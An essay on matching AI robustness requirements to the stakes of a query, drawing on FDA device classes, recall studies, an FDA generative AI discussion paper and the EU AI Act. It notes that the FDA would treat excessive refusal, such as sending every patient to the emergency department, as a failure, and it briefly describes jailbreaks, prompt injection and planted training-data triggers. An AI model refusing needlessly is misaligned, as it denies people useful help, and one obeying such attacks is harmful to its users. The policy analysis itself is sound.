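# Matching AI Robustness Requirements to the Stakes of a Query, on the Model of Medical Device Classes

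## What it means to match robustness to stakes

Medical device regulators ask manufacturers for more evidence when a product's failure could do more harm. By the same principle, an AI system could have to meet a stricter standard of robustness (roughly, dependability under varied and difficult inputs) on questions where a wrong answer is dangerous than on questions where it would do little harm. This is hardest to apply to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, because people ask both kinds of question through the same text box.

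Suppose someone asks such an assistant what to put on a poison ivy rash, and it suggests hydrocortisone cream. The same person then writes that their chest hurts and asks whether to go to the emergency department. The software only supplies information in both exchanges, but a wrong answer about the rash leaves the person itching for a few more days, while if it wrongly tells them to stay at home with chest pain, they may die of a heart attack. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, used both cases in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which produces new text or images. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy for device makers, the agency rated the rash as low risk and the chest pain as high risk. Should both answers have to meet the same standard?

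### The four parts of robustness

Robustness is how reliably a system gives acceptable outputs when people reword their questions, ask unusual ones, use the system in conditions unlike those of its training data, or deliberately try to make it fail. Declining to answer can be acceptable. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and declines to answer or passes the question to a person. But Innolitics reports that the FDA would treat excessive refusal as a failure and count sending every patient to the emergency department as a harm.

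The most ordinary test of robustness is to repeat or reword a question. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and a small change in phrasing can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured both effects on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They gave the models general research tasks and simulated customer service requests, ran each task five times, and then ran five paraphrases of it. Their score for rewording is the accuracy on the paraphrases divided by the accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. Most of the models handled injected technical faults well, such as error messages from a tool, but their sensitivity to paraphrase varied much more. This is a problem for any system that takes questions from the public, because people describe the same symptom,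 such as chest pain, in different words.

Unusual inputs are requests that the training data hardly covered. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specification* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives sample tests for a chatbot that handles over-the-counter medicines. These include questions about nonexistent drugs, requests unrelated to medicine, and questions from patients who give only part of the information needed. The paper also suggests showing a model a chest X-ray and asking it to diagnose a knee injury, to see whether it points out that it lacks the relevant image.

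Sometimes each question looks normal but the conditions around it have changed. The symptoms of a disease change, or a system built on records from one population starts to serve another. The software around a model also changes. Rabanser and colleagues tested for this by changing date formats and renaming fields in the tools their models used.

Hostile inputs come from someone who wants the system to fail. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, and a prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers can also corrupt a model's training data or plant a trigger in it that sets off bad behaviour later. People often leave this part out when they talk about robustness. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their study by design. The FDA's list of things to test, as Innolitics sets it out, puts paraphrases and repeated runs under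 one heading and adversarial prompting under another. A buyer who sees a good robustness score therefore needs to ask which of the four parts it covers.

How much each of the four parts matters also depends on the question. A person with chest pain may well describe it in a panic and with typing errors but has no reason to attack the assistant, whereas a person who wants a drug they cannot legally obtain has a strong reason to do so. Xian and colleagues similarly argue that testers should start from the failures they expect in a given use, because there are too many possible distortions to test them all. Current practice falls well short of this. In their review of more than 50 biomedical models, about 32% had no robustness assessment and about another 32% had a very limited one.

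### Why average accuracy is not enough

Developers usually report a model's performance as a single average, the share of test questions it got right. Pan and colleagues hold that this average measures capability, and that a claim of reliability also requires a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions.

Two assistants with the same average accuracy can fail on questions with very different stakes. Suppose each assistant answers 100 health questions, each phrased ten ways, and gets 980 of the 1,000 answers right. Assistant A gets one phrasing wrong on each of 20 questions about minor rashes. Assistant B gets all ten phrasings wrong on two questions about heart attacks with unusual symptoms.

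| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 1,000 | 980 | 980 |
| Questions right in all ten phrasings, out of 100 | 80 | 98 |
| Consistency score | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Result on its worst question | 9 of 10, a minor rash | 0 of 10, a heart attack |

The consistency score in the table uses a formula from Rabanser and colleagues, who apply it to repeated runs. The score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² across questions, where *p* is the share of right answers to each question. A question scores 1 if the system always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and 0 if the system gets it right half the time. Assistant B has a higher consistency score than A and answers more questions correctly every time. Yet most people would want A to advise them, because in B's worst case a person having a heart attack gets bad advice however they phrase the question. Counting errors more carefully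 does not reveal this problem unless someone also records how much harm each error could do.

A model that is nearly perfect on average can still fall short of dependable performance, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Some drop is expected, since a system that is right 97% of the time has about an 89% chance of being right four times in a row if its errors are independent. These figures cannot serve as an error rate for medical advice, because the researchers chose questions that it would be surprising for a model to fail, and most of the wrong answers involved reading images.

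Better models may not close the gap on their own. Over the 24 months of releases that Rabanser and colleagues studied, accuracy rose quickly, but the study's overall reliability score rose only a little. Newer models estimated their chances of success more accurately and broke rules less often, but their consistency from run to run hardly improved.

### Stakes and tiers

The stakes of a question are how much harm a wrong answer could cause, taking into account how likely someone is to rely on it. Reliance matters because a wrong answer does no harm if everyone ignores it. The same question can therefore have different stakes for different readers. A cardiologist will probably notice bad advice about chest pain, but a patient may not. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that functions aimed at patients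 may warrant heightened controls for this reason.

Stakes do not depend on how good the system is. That is the job of the failure rate, the share of questions on which the system gives an unacceptable output. The two combine in a simple way:

expected harm per question = failure rate × stakes

If a wrong answer about chest pain does a thousand times as much harm as a wrong answer about a rash, the system needs a failure rate a thousand times lower on chest pain to keep the expected harm equal. Rabanser and colleagues score safety in a similar way, multiplying the probability that a system breaks a rule by the severity of the breach. They also warn against relying on averages, since a system can behave well 99% of the time and do catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%. They therefore keep safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate, hard limit. The expected-harm calculation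 supports requiring lower failure rates as stakes rise, but it doesn't settle whether some harms also need an absolute ceiling.

Nobody can write a separate standard for every question, so a workable scheme sorts questions into tiers. A tier is a range of stakes that shares one set of robustness and evidence requirements. The question about the rash would be in a low tier, and the one about the chest pain would be in a high tier.

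US law already sorts medical devices into classes I, II and III, which determine the controls each device must meet. FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* explains that the agency assigns a device's class according to its risks and the controls needed to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The classes are a natural model for AI because they legally tie the evidence required to the potential harm, and because the FDA is now asking how far similar reasoning can extend to generative AI.

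### The case for scaling, and a doubt about it

If a regulator or company holds every answer an assistant gives to the standard that chest pain deserves, questions about rashes need the same expert-written tests, clinician review and readiness to decline when in doubt. The assistant becomes expensive to release and tiresome to use, and it tells people with an itch to see a doctor. If the single standard is instead the one that suits rashes, the assistant can go on sale with an error rate on chest pain that no hospital would accept. Any standard between the two wastes effort on rashes and still leaves people with chest pain underprotected.

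The same model answers both questions, so the robustness its developer builds in for chest pain carries over to rashes to some extent. But much of the burden of robustness lies outside the model, in testing, human review and withheld answers, and a developer can adjust all of these by topic.

Experience with AI tools offers some support. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the output before it takes effect. They recommend that reliability requirements rise with a system's autonomy. They also note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when left unattended. Autonomy is only part of stakes, though. The assistant that answers the chest pain question takes no action, and only the frightened person who asked is in a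 position to check its answer.

One weakness of scaling robustness to stakes is that it rates each question separately. An assistant with very many users may give so many slightly harmful answers that together they do more harm than a few gravely harmful ones. Low tiers therefore still need some robustness standard.

A more basic doubt about the comparison with devices is that an insulin pump has one purpose, which its maker can state in advance, while a chatbot's purpose changes with each question, sometimes within a single conversation. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an analysis by the health law firm Hall Render, lists difficulties that the FDA sees, including open-ended inputs, unclear boundaries of intended use, and conversations that begin as general information and shift towards instructions. A narrow product can avoid much of this.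 For example, the pharmacy chatbot that Xian and colleagues sketch has a set subject, a limit of 12 conversational turns and a rule to refuse requests for prescription drugs. A general-purpose assistant has no such limits, so it is unclear which uses its developer would be promising robustness for.

### A regulator's rule and a developer's own standard

Either the law or the company that makes a system could set tiers of this sort, but the law currently covers only some systems. The FDA regulates a product only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, and as Hall Render notes, containing AI does not by itself make it one. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled devices sketches a framework that rates a function by how independently it acts and how bad a wrong output would be. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical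 Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, says the FDA could scale the evidence it asks for to a device's risk. It also says the paper leaves unclear which generative AI functions count as devices and how the framework would map onto Classes I to III.

None of this is binding yet. On its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA describes the paper as a basis for discussion, not guidance or a change of policy. Formal policy may take years. Covington recalls that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance documents followed years later.

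A developer can act sooner than a regulator and can cover subjects that no device law reaches, such as legal or financial advice. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an AI agent from a closed trial to real customers, and could set stricter limits for a coding agent that can delete data. But the company that sets such a threshold can also lower it as a launch date approaches, and it usually grades its own tests. A regulator can require independent evidence and keep a product off the market. Developers and regulators could use the same tiers, but an outsider has much less reason to trust the voluntary version unless the company publishes its thresholds and lets others check the results.

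Whoever sets the standard faces much the same tasks in roughly the same order. They can start by learning how device regulators match evidence to potential harm. Then they have to decide whether to classify a model, a product, one of its functions or a single query, and rate its stakes. Next they set a robustness figure for each tier and test against it before and after release. Some people will dispute their tier and others will design products to fall just under a boundary, so the scheme needs a way to settle disputes and limit gaming. Last, they have to enforce the scheme in a running system, where software must detect that a question about chest pain has higher stakes than the question about a rash it handled a minute earlier.

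## How device regulators match evidence to potential harm

Congress created the three US device classes in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The FDA still defends them with an argument much like the one for AI tiers. In *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the agency argues that needlessly strict review of lower-risk devices would raise costs, delay patients' access and take staff away from reviewing high-risk and novel ones.

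The FDA has sorted medical devices into about 1,700 generic types and assigned each type a class (*Classify Your Medical Device*). The types can be narrow. For example, soft contact lenses for daily wear are one type and lenses for extended wear are another (Rogers, 2025, *Regulating the Innovators*). A manufacturer looks for the type that fits its product, and the regulation for that type lists the class and requirements.

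### The three US classes

All devices have to meet basic requirements that the law calls general controls. According to *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023), a report for Congress, the manufacturer must, among other things, register its premises, list the product with the FDA, follow good manufacturing practice, label the device properly and report injuries. For Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, these controls are enough.

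Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for a particular type of device. These can include performance standards, special labelling, patient registries or studies after release. Class III devices need general controls plus premarket approval (PMA), in which the FDA reviews evidence that the individual device is safe and effective before anyone can sell it. This class is for devices that sustain life, are important in preventing serious impairment of health, or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

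| Class | Requirements | Example | Share of product codes, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | General controls | Elastic bandage | 33.9% |
| II (moderate risk) | General and special controls | Powered wheelchair | 51.2% |
| III (high risk) | General controls and premarket approval | Implantable pacemaker | 7.5% |

The shares come from *FDA Medical Device Product Codes* (Chen, 2026), which counted 7,075 codes in the agency's database. The codes subdivide the generic types, and about 7% have no class yet. An FDA consumer page gives quite different shares (47%, 43% and 10%) but no date for them.

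These figures count kinds of device, and very few individual products go through the full Class III process. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that only 310 of the 28,556 devices that reached the US market through premarket approval (PMA) or the lighter 510(k) route between 2008 and 2017, about 1%, had PMA.

### Why a new kind of device starts in Class III

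According to the FDA, any device that was not on the US market before May 28, 1976 automatically starts in Class III, the same class as pacemakers, however low its risk. The main exception is a device that is substantially equivalent to one of a type already in Class I or II.

Rogers describes the strict default as a way to ensure safety while the risks of a new kind of device are unknown, which is why it fits a system based on risk. It also means that the manufacturer, which knows the product best, has to make the case for lighter treatment.

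For two decades, manufacturers had no convenient way to move a new device out of the default class. Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 for new devices of low or moderate risk. At first, a manufacturer had to file a 510(k), wait for the FDA to find that the device had no equivalent, and only then request a lower class. Since 2012, manufacturers have been able to make that request without filing a 510(k) first.

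### Four routes to market

The evidence a manufacturer has to produce depends on its route, and the class only partly determines the route.

A bedpan is exempt from FDA review, so its manufacturer can register, list the product and start selling it without sending the agency any evidence that it works. The FDA's general controls still apply.

A new tibia nail, the rod that surgeons fix inside a broken shinbone, is a Class II device and would normally need 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that the nail is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market. In *Step 3*, a guide to the regulatory routes, the FDA defines this as having the same intended use and technological characteristics. Dubin and colleagues say that such applications often rely on laboratory bench tests and a descriptive comparison. Only a small percentage need clinical data.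 Even so, the average application now runs to more than 1,000 pages.

A De Novo request is for a device with no predicate, so the manufacturer has to propose controls and explain why they would make the device reasonably safe and effective. A successful request creates a new device type, and later manufacturers can use the first product as a predicate. The genetic testing company 23andMe used De Novo for a consumer test that reports a person's inherited risk of certain diseases. The FDA put genetic health risk tests in Class II, with extensive labelling requirements, and exempted them from 510(k) review in some circumstances.

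To get premarket approval for an implantable pacemaker, its manufacturer must use evidence from clinical trials to show that the likely benefits outweigh the risks and that the device will significantly help a large part of its target population. The manufacturer cannot use data about one device to support another. Yet the trials are often weaker than one might expect. Only 27% of the studies behind approved cardiovascular devices were randomised and 14% were blinded in any way, according to an analysis cited by Dubin and colleagues.

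Chen reports that the standard application fees for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 were $26,067 for a 510(k), $173,782 for a De Novo request and $579,272 for a PMA. Producing the evidence costs far more. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms that put the average cost of getting a device through the FDA at $24 million by 510(k) and $75 million by PMA. Companies therefore have good reason to present their products as similar to existing ones.

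### What a 510(k) leaves unproven

Premarket approval (PMA) requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, while a 510(k) requires evidence that it resembles an earlier device, called the predicate. If nobody tested the predicate properly, the resemblance proves little. Class II implants are often sold without first being tested on patients, though a patient who learns that an implant is in Class II may assume that it was.

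The weakness grows when devices form a chain. Suppose device B differs from device A only in its coating, C differs from B only in its power source, and D differs from C only in the part of the body it treats. Each comparison may be reasonable, but nobody has compared D with A. Researchers call this predicate creep, and *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* lists metal-on-metal hip implants among the failures that others have traced to it. The chains can be long and tangled. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicates of the 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 as far back as public records allowed, and found 771 links among 477 meshes.

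For decades, the FDA cleared some Class III devices by comparing them with existing ones. After the 1976 law, it let certain older high-risk types use this route, known as 510(k), until it either lowered their class or required full applications. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of US and EU evidence, cites a government audit that found 342 such 510(k) applications between 2003 and 2007, of which the FDA cleared 228. In 2009 the agency began a programme to decide how to regulate the remaining types.

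Manufacturers can also change an approved Class III device over time by filing supplements to its original application, often with little or no clinical data. One such change led to a recall of Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall.

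In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an expert body that advises the US government, recommended phasing out 510(k) clearance. The FDA kept the process but has become stricter about predicates. Since 1976 it has stopped manufacturers from using 1,758 devices as predicates, and it made 84% of those decisions in 2012 or later.

### The four European classes

The European Union has four classes: I for low risk, IIa and IIb for the middle range, and III for high risk. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, the FDA assigns classes to product types, whereas Europe uses general classification rules. A European manufacturer works out which rule fits its product. A new kind of device can go straight into a low class if a rule puts it there, without anything like a De Novo request.

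Who assesses a device also depends on its class. For most devices above Class I, the manufacturer must use a notified body, a usually private organisation that national authorities have designated to check devices. The manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it only after this assessment. Moving a device to a lower class can therefore remove outside review. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic Devices Regulations* (2025) describes this as the key benefit of a European Commission plan to lower the class of certain devices, including some software. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, however, predicts that almost all medical software will stay in Class IIa or above.

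Europe is also stricter about using evidence from another device. The manufacturer has to show that the two devices are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent, and needs sufficient access to the other device's data. Under the Commission's plan, it would no longer need a contract with the other manufacturer, but both of these requirements would remain.

The EU's experience shows that stricter rules can cause problems when the transition is too short. Its current device regulation took effect in 2021, after concerns about safety and limited data under the old rules. But the notified bodies could not recheck all the devices already on sale in time, and many manufacturers were not ready. According to the European Commission, this created a risk of shortages, and the EU extended the transition to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's class. MedTech Dive reports that there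 were 51 notified bodies by October 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still lists delays in patients' access to devices among the problems that the Commission's plan aims to fix.

A device's risk class in Europe doesn't determine what an AI developer has to test. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a literature review, notes that the device regulation doesn't specify how to conduct studies of AI devices. Developers mostly validate them on data that resemble the training data, so a device can pass and still fail when patients or conditions change.

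### Do the classes track the danger?

Recalls offer a way to check a device's class against what happened later. Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order to device classes, so a Class I recall is the most serious kind, for products with a high probability of causing serious injury or death.

For years the 510(k) route seemed unsafe because recall figures were not adjusted for the number of devices it brings to market. Of 113 recalls of the most serious kind between 2005 and 2009, 80 (71%) involved devices with 510(k) clearance. If about 99% of the devices that reach the market through the two routes have 510(k) clearance, 71% is less than their share. Dubin and colleagues corrected for this by following individual devices from clearance or approval until the end of 2019.

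| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices, 2008–2017 | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of any recall within 9 years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within 9 years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Adjusted for time on the market, the recall rate for devices with premarket approval was 2.7 times that for 510(k) devices, and the Class I recall rate was 7.3 times as high. Over nine years, 12.6% of 510(k) devices were recalled, or about 1.5% a year, which is consistent with the FDA's claim that fewer than 2% have a recall each year.

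So the classes do identify the more dangerous devices. That doesn't mean premarket approval makes devices worse, because Class III contains the products that can do the most harm, and the FDA watches them more closely after release. The same pacemaker might have had even more recalls after a lighter review. But the figures suggest that stricter review doesn't make high-risk devices fail less often than low-risk ones. Device regulation requires more evidence for high-risk products, but they remain riskier, so it doesn't obviously deliver a lower failure rate where the stakes are higher.

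The 510(k) route also covers devices that vary widely in risk. In the same study, companies recalled 16.1% of radiology devices but only 2.6% of physical medicine devices, and almost all devices in both groups had come through that route.

Evidence gathered before approval can miss serious problems with a device. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that Mooghali and colleagues examined 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 35.2% had had a serious recall, typically 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main trials had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months. Most features of the devices and their trials did not predict recall, but a few did. Class I recalls were more common among life-supporting or life-sustaining devices (23.3%, against 4.5% of the rest) and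 among cardiovascular devices (16.2% against 4.3%). Devices required to undergo a further study after approval had more serious recalls (40.0% against 22.6%). A third of the devices that relied on single-group trials without controls later had a Class I recall, against 6.3% of those whose trials had a concurrent control group.

A predicate's recall record is a useful warning sign for a new 510(k) device. US rules let a manufacturer use a device with a Class I recall as a predicate. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) covers 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 44.1% had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. New devices with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

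A larger study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), found a weaker link. It covers 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018, of which 11.4% had been recalled by the end of 2020. Devices with three or more predicates under ongoing recall were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled, but only 0.8% of devices had that many. Devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls. Neither study shows that a bad predicate causes the later failure, because some kinds of device are harder to make safely. Still, a predicate's recall history is public and easy to look up, so there is little reason to ignore it.

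### The evidence behind AI-enabled devices

The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are in Class II and came through the 510(k) route. None appeared to use generative AI, so their record concerns tools such as scan readers and provides little direct evidence about chatbots.

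The clinical evidence behind FDA-authorised AI devices is patchy. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that about half had a clinical performance study at the time of authorisation, and that for a quarter the documents stated that there was none. Most of the studies used existing data, and only 2% involved randomised trials. Fewer than a third reported results by sex. Hardly any devices have been tested to see whether they improve patients' health, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

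Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall.

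*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for more caution. Among its 903 devices, companies had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But recalls were also more common among devices that combined software with hardware (12.1%) than among software-only devices (2.1%). The gap between devices with and without a clinical study shrank once the researchers adjusted for this and other differences. For a typical device, their model estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.

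The two teams drew on much the same FDA list, so their results are not independent. Both results fit the view that untested AI devices fail more often, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Recalls are also a poor way to detect some of the failures that matter most here. When software misses a tumour, the doctor and patient may never find out why, whereas surgeons notice a cracked implant.

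### What happened when devices moved down a class

Recall studies compare different devices under different rules. Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, came closer to an experiment by studying what happened when the FDA moved a device type to a lower class. The study covers 12 moves from Class III to II that the agency made on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, and a larger group of moves from Class II to I. For each one Rogers found similar device types that had stayed where they were, and calculated:

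effect = change in the reclassified types − change in the comparison types

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected all devices, such as general growth in patenting. The method works only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the moves, and Rogers found no sign that they were diverging in the decade before.

Moving device types from Class III to Class II more than doubled patents and new devices. It also raised the number of new firms entering by about 600%, though from a base of only one firm per device type every ten years. The least experienced firms submitted about 850% more new devices and the most experienced about 50% more, which suggests that the old rules had mainly held back companies that didn't know how to deal with the FDA. Moving device types from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on innovation, but the prices of medical procedures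 that used the devices fell by 32%. That estimate is based on 15 device types, and it was less than half as large when Rogers used human coders to match devices with procedures.

Deaths and other serious events showed no consistent change after devices moved from Class III to II, although Rogers's preferred estimate provides weak evidence of more hospitalisations. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version, called these results mixed and somewhat noisy. After moves from Class II to I, reported hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%.

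Rogers attributes the safety gains from looser regulation to the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s, a manufacturer with a Class II device could often defend itself against injured patients' claims by pointing to its FDA clearance. If the device was moved to Class I, the manufacturer lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Large firms, which have assets to lose, improved more than small ones, which could escape liability through bankruptcy. Another round of reclassifications in 2015, when the defence had already gone, brought no safety improvement.

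The age of the technology also mattered. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to II stops raising the share of serious events once the type is about 30 years old, and moving one from II to I stops doing so after about 63 years. Both numbers are rough, but the pattern makes sense because by then people know how the device fails. The FDA chose types that already looked fairly safe for their class, so the results don't show what would happen if it moved devices down at random.

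### What to copy and what to avoid

The best idea to copy from device regulation is that new functions start in the top tier by default. When a developer adds advice on insulin doses to an assistant, nobody has a record of how that function fails, so it should start there. The scheme also needs a way to move functions to a lower tier from the first day, or developers of harmless new functions will pay for tests they don't need. In the De Novo process, the regulator writes down the controls that justified the lower class, so the next company can follow them.

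General controls are worth copying as well. Even a bandage manufacturer has to report injuries. If an AI scheme required incident reports for questions about rashes as well as chest pain, the reports could reveal small harms that add up over many users, as well as questions that are in the wrong tier.

The main practice for AI developers to avoid is the use of predicates, which would let each new version inherit the results of the last. Device makers can argue that clinical trials are slow and expensive, but an automated test costs little to rerun, so AI developers should repeat it for every version, even though they release new ones often. A trial with patients is harder to repeat, so a developer could instead compare the new version with the last one that went through a full trial. Comparing it with its immediate predecessor could let small differences accumulate unnoticed. A version that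 its developer withdrew for safety reasons shouldn't serve as a comparison.

A tier also needs a maximum failure rate, and the evidence that a system meets it should be public. A device's class mostly determines what kind of review it gets, so Class II came to include both products tested in clinical trials and products that nobody had tried on a patient.

Approval in the top tier should probably be provisional. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would suit AI because a popular assistant may get more questions about chest pain in a month than any trial could include.

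Rogers's findings support moving functions down a tier as experience builds up, but the age thresholds don't suit chatbots. No chatbot has 30 years of history, and a new model may fail in ways the old one didn't. A scheme could count monitored answers instead of years and restart the count after a major model change. It should also ensure people can still sue when a low-tier function injures them, because the safety gains in Rogers's study seem to have depended on that. If the scheme relies on outside assessors, it needs enough of them before the rules take effect, or its deadlines will have to be extended, as the EU's were.

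## Deciding what to classify: the model, the product, the function or the query

A tier for AI could apply to a model, a product built on it, one of the many functions the product performs in conversations, a whole conversation, or a single query within one.

| Unit | Who can classify it | When | Evidence that can exist in advance | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Its developer or a regulator | Before release | General benchmarks, tests for dangerous abilities | The product's instructions, users and purpose |
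| Product in its domain | The product's maker, using a legal list of uses | Before sale | Tests and studies for the stated purpose | Uses the maker did not state, and differences between questions |
| Function | The maker, with a regulator's agreement | Before the function goes live | Test questions and clinical studies for that function | Functions nobody listed, and shifts from one to another |
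| Conversation | The maker for typical courses, software for real ones | Before release and as it unfolds | Simulated and recorded conversations | Courses nobody foresaw, and facts the person never mentions |
| Query | Software | When it arrives | Results on similar queries only | Earlier messages, who is asking and why |

Larger units are easier to test before release, but smaller ones give a better idea of what could go wrong. This is true only up to a point, because a query can be quite uninformative without the rest of its conversation.

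### Why the model alone is too coarse

A scheme that classified models would be the easiest to run, because few companies make the most capable ones and one set of tests would cover every product built on them. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does this in part. It sets duties for developers of general-purpose models and adds more for models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Classifying models makes sense for dangers present in every product built on them, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon. But a regulator can't tell from the amount of computing behind an assistant whether people will ask it about rashes or heart attacks.

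FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's advisers, notes that developers do not generally intend their foundation models to be medical devices. These models can be adapted to many tasks, and a different company usually builds the medical application. In the FDA's example, one product could use a foundation model to find tumour tissue in a biopsy image, and another could use the same model to chat about the image and the pathology report.

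The agency takes the same position in its 2026 discussion paper. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA would evaluate the final product that users see, configured as it will be in real use, rather than the model alone. The law firm alert *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) explains that a model's benchmark results are unlikely to be enough, because the product's prompts, the documents it retrieves, its guardrails and its interface all affect how it performs. For example, two companies might build on the same model, but only one might instruct it to send anyone with crushing chest pain to an emergency department.

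Information about the model is still useful to whoever assesses the product. The FDA is considering voluntary master files, which would let a model's developer confidentially give the agency details such as known limitations, failure modes and results for different groups of patients. A device maker could then refer to the file in its own application without seeing the contents. Hall Render stresses that such a file would not clear the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

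### Classifying products by domain: the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the largest attempt so far to classify AI by what people use it for. It bans a few practices and places strict duties on high-risk systems. Some other systems only have to meet transparency rules, such as marking the images they generate as artificial. The rest, such as spam filters, have almost no duties.

Most medical AI would become high-risk under the AI Act through product law, which is one of two routes into that category. *Doctor Chatbot* (Hauglid and Mahler, 2023), an analysis of the draft Act, explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. In Europe, that covers most devices above Class I. The Act therefore uses the device classes and adds its own requirements, including one on robustness.

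The other way is through Annex III, a list of high-risk uses. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Hauglid and Mahler thought most of the draft list had little to do with medicine, though the final version includes systems for emergency patient triage. A listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if its provider documents that it poses no significant risk.

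Almost none of the high-risk duties apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duties under the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | In force since February 2025. New bans on sexual images of real people without their consent, and on child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026 |
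| General-purpose models | In force |
| Transparency | Mostly in force since 2 August 2026. Older generative systems have had to mark their output since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Omnibus did not suspend the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models. Device law still applies to AI that counts as a medical device. But for now, the AI Act's high-risk tier imposes few requirements. Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin will mostly be exempt until their makers change the design significantly, so developers have some reason to release early.

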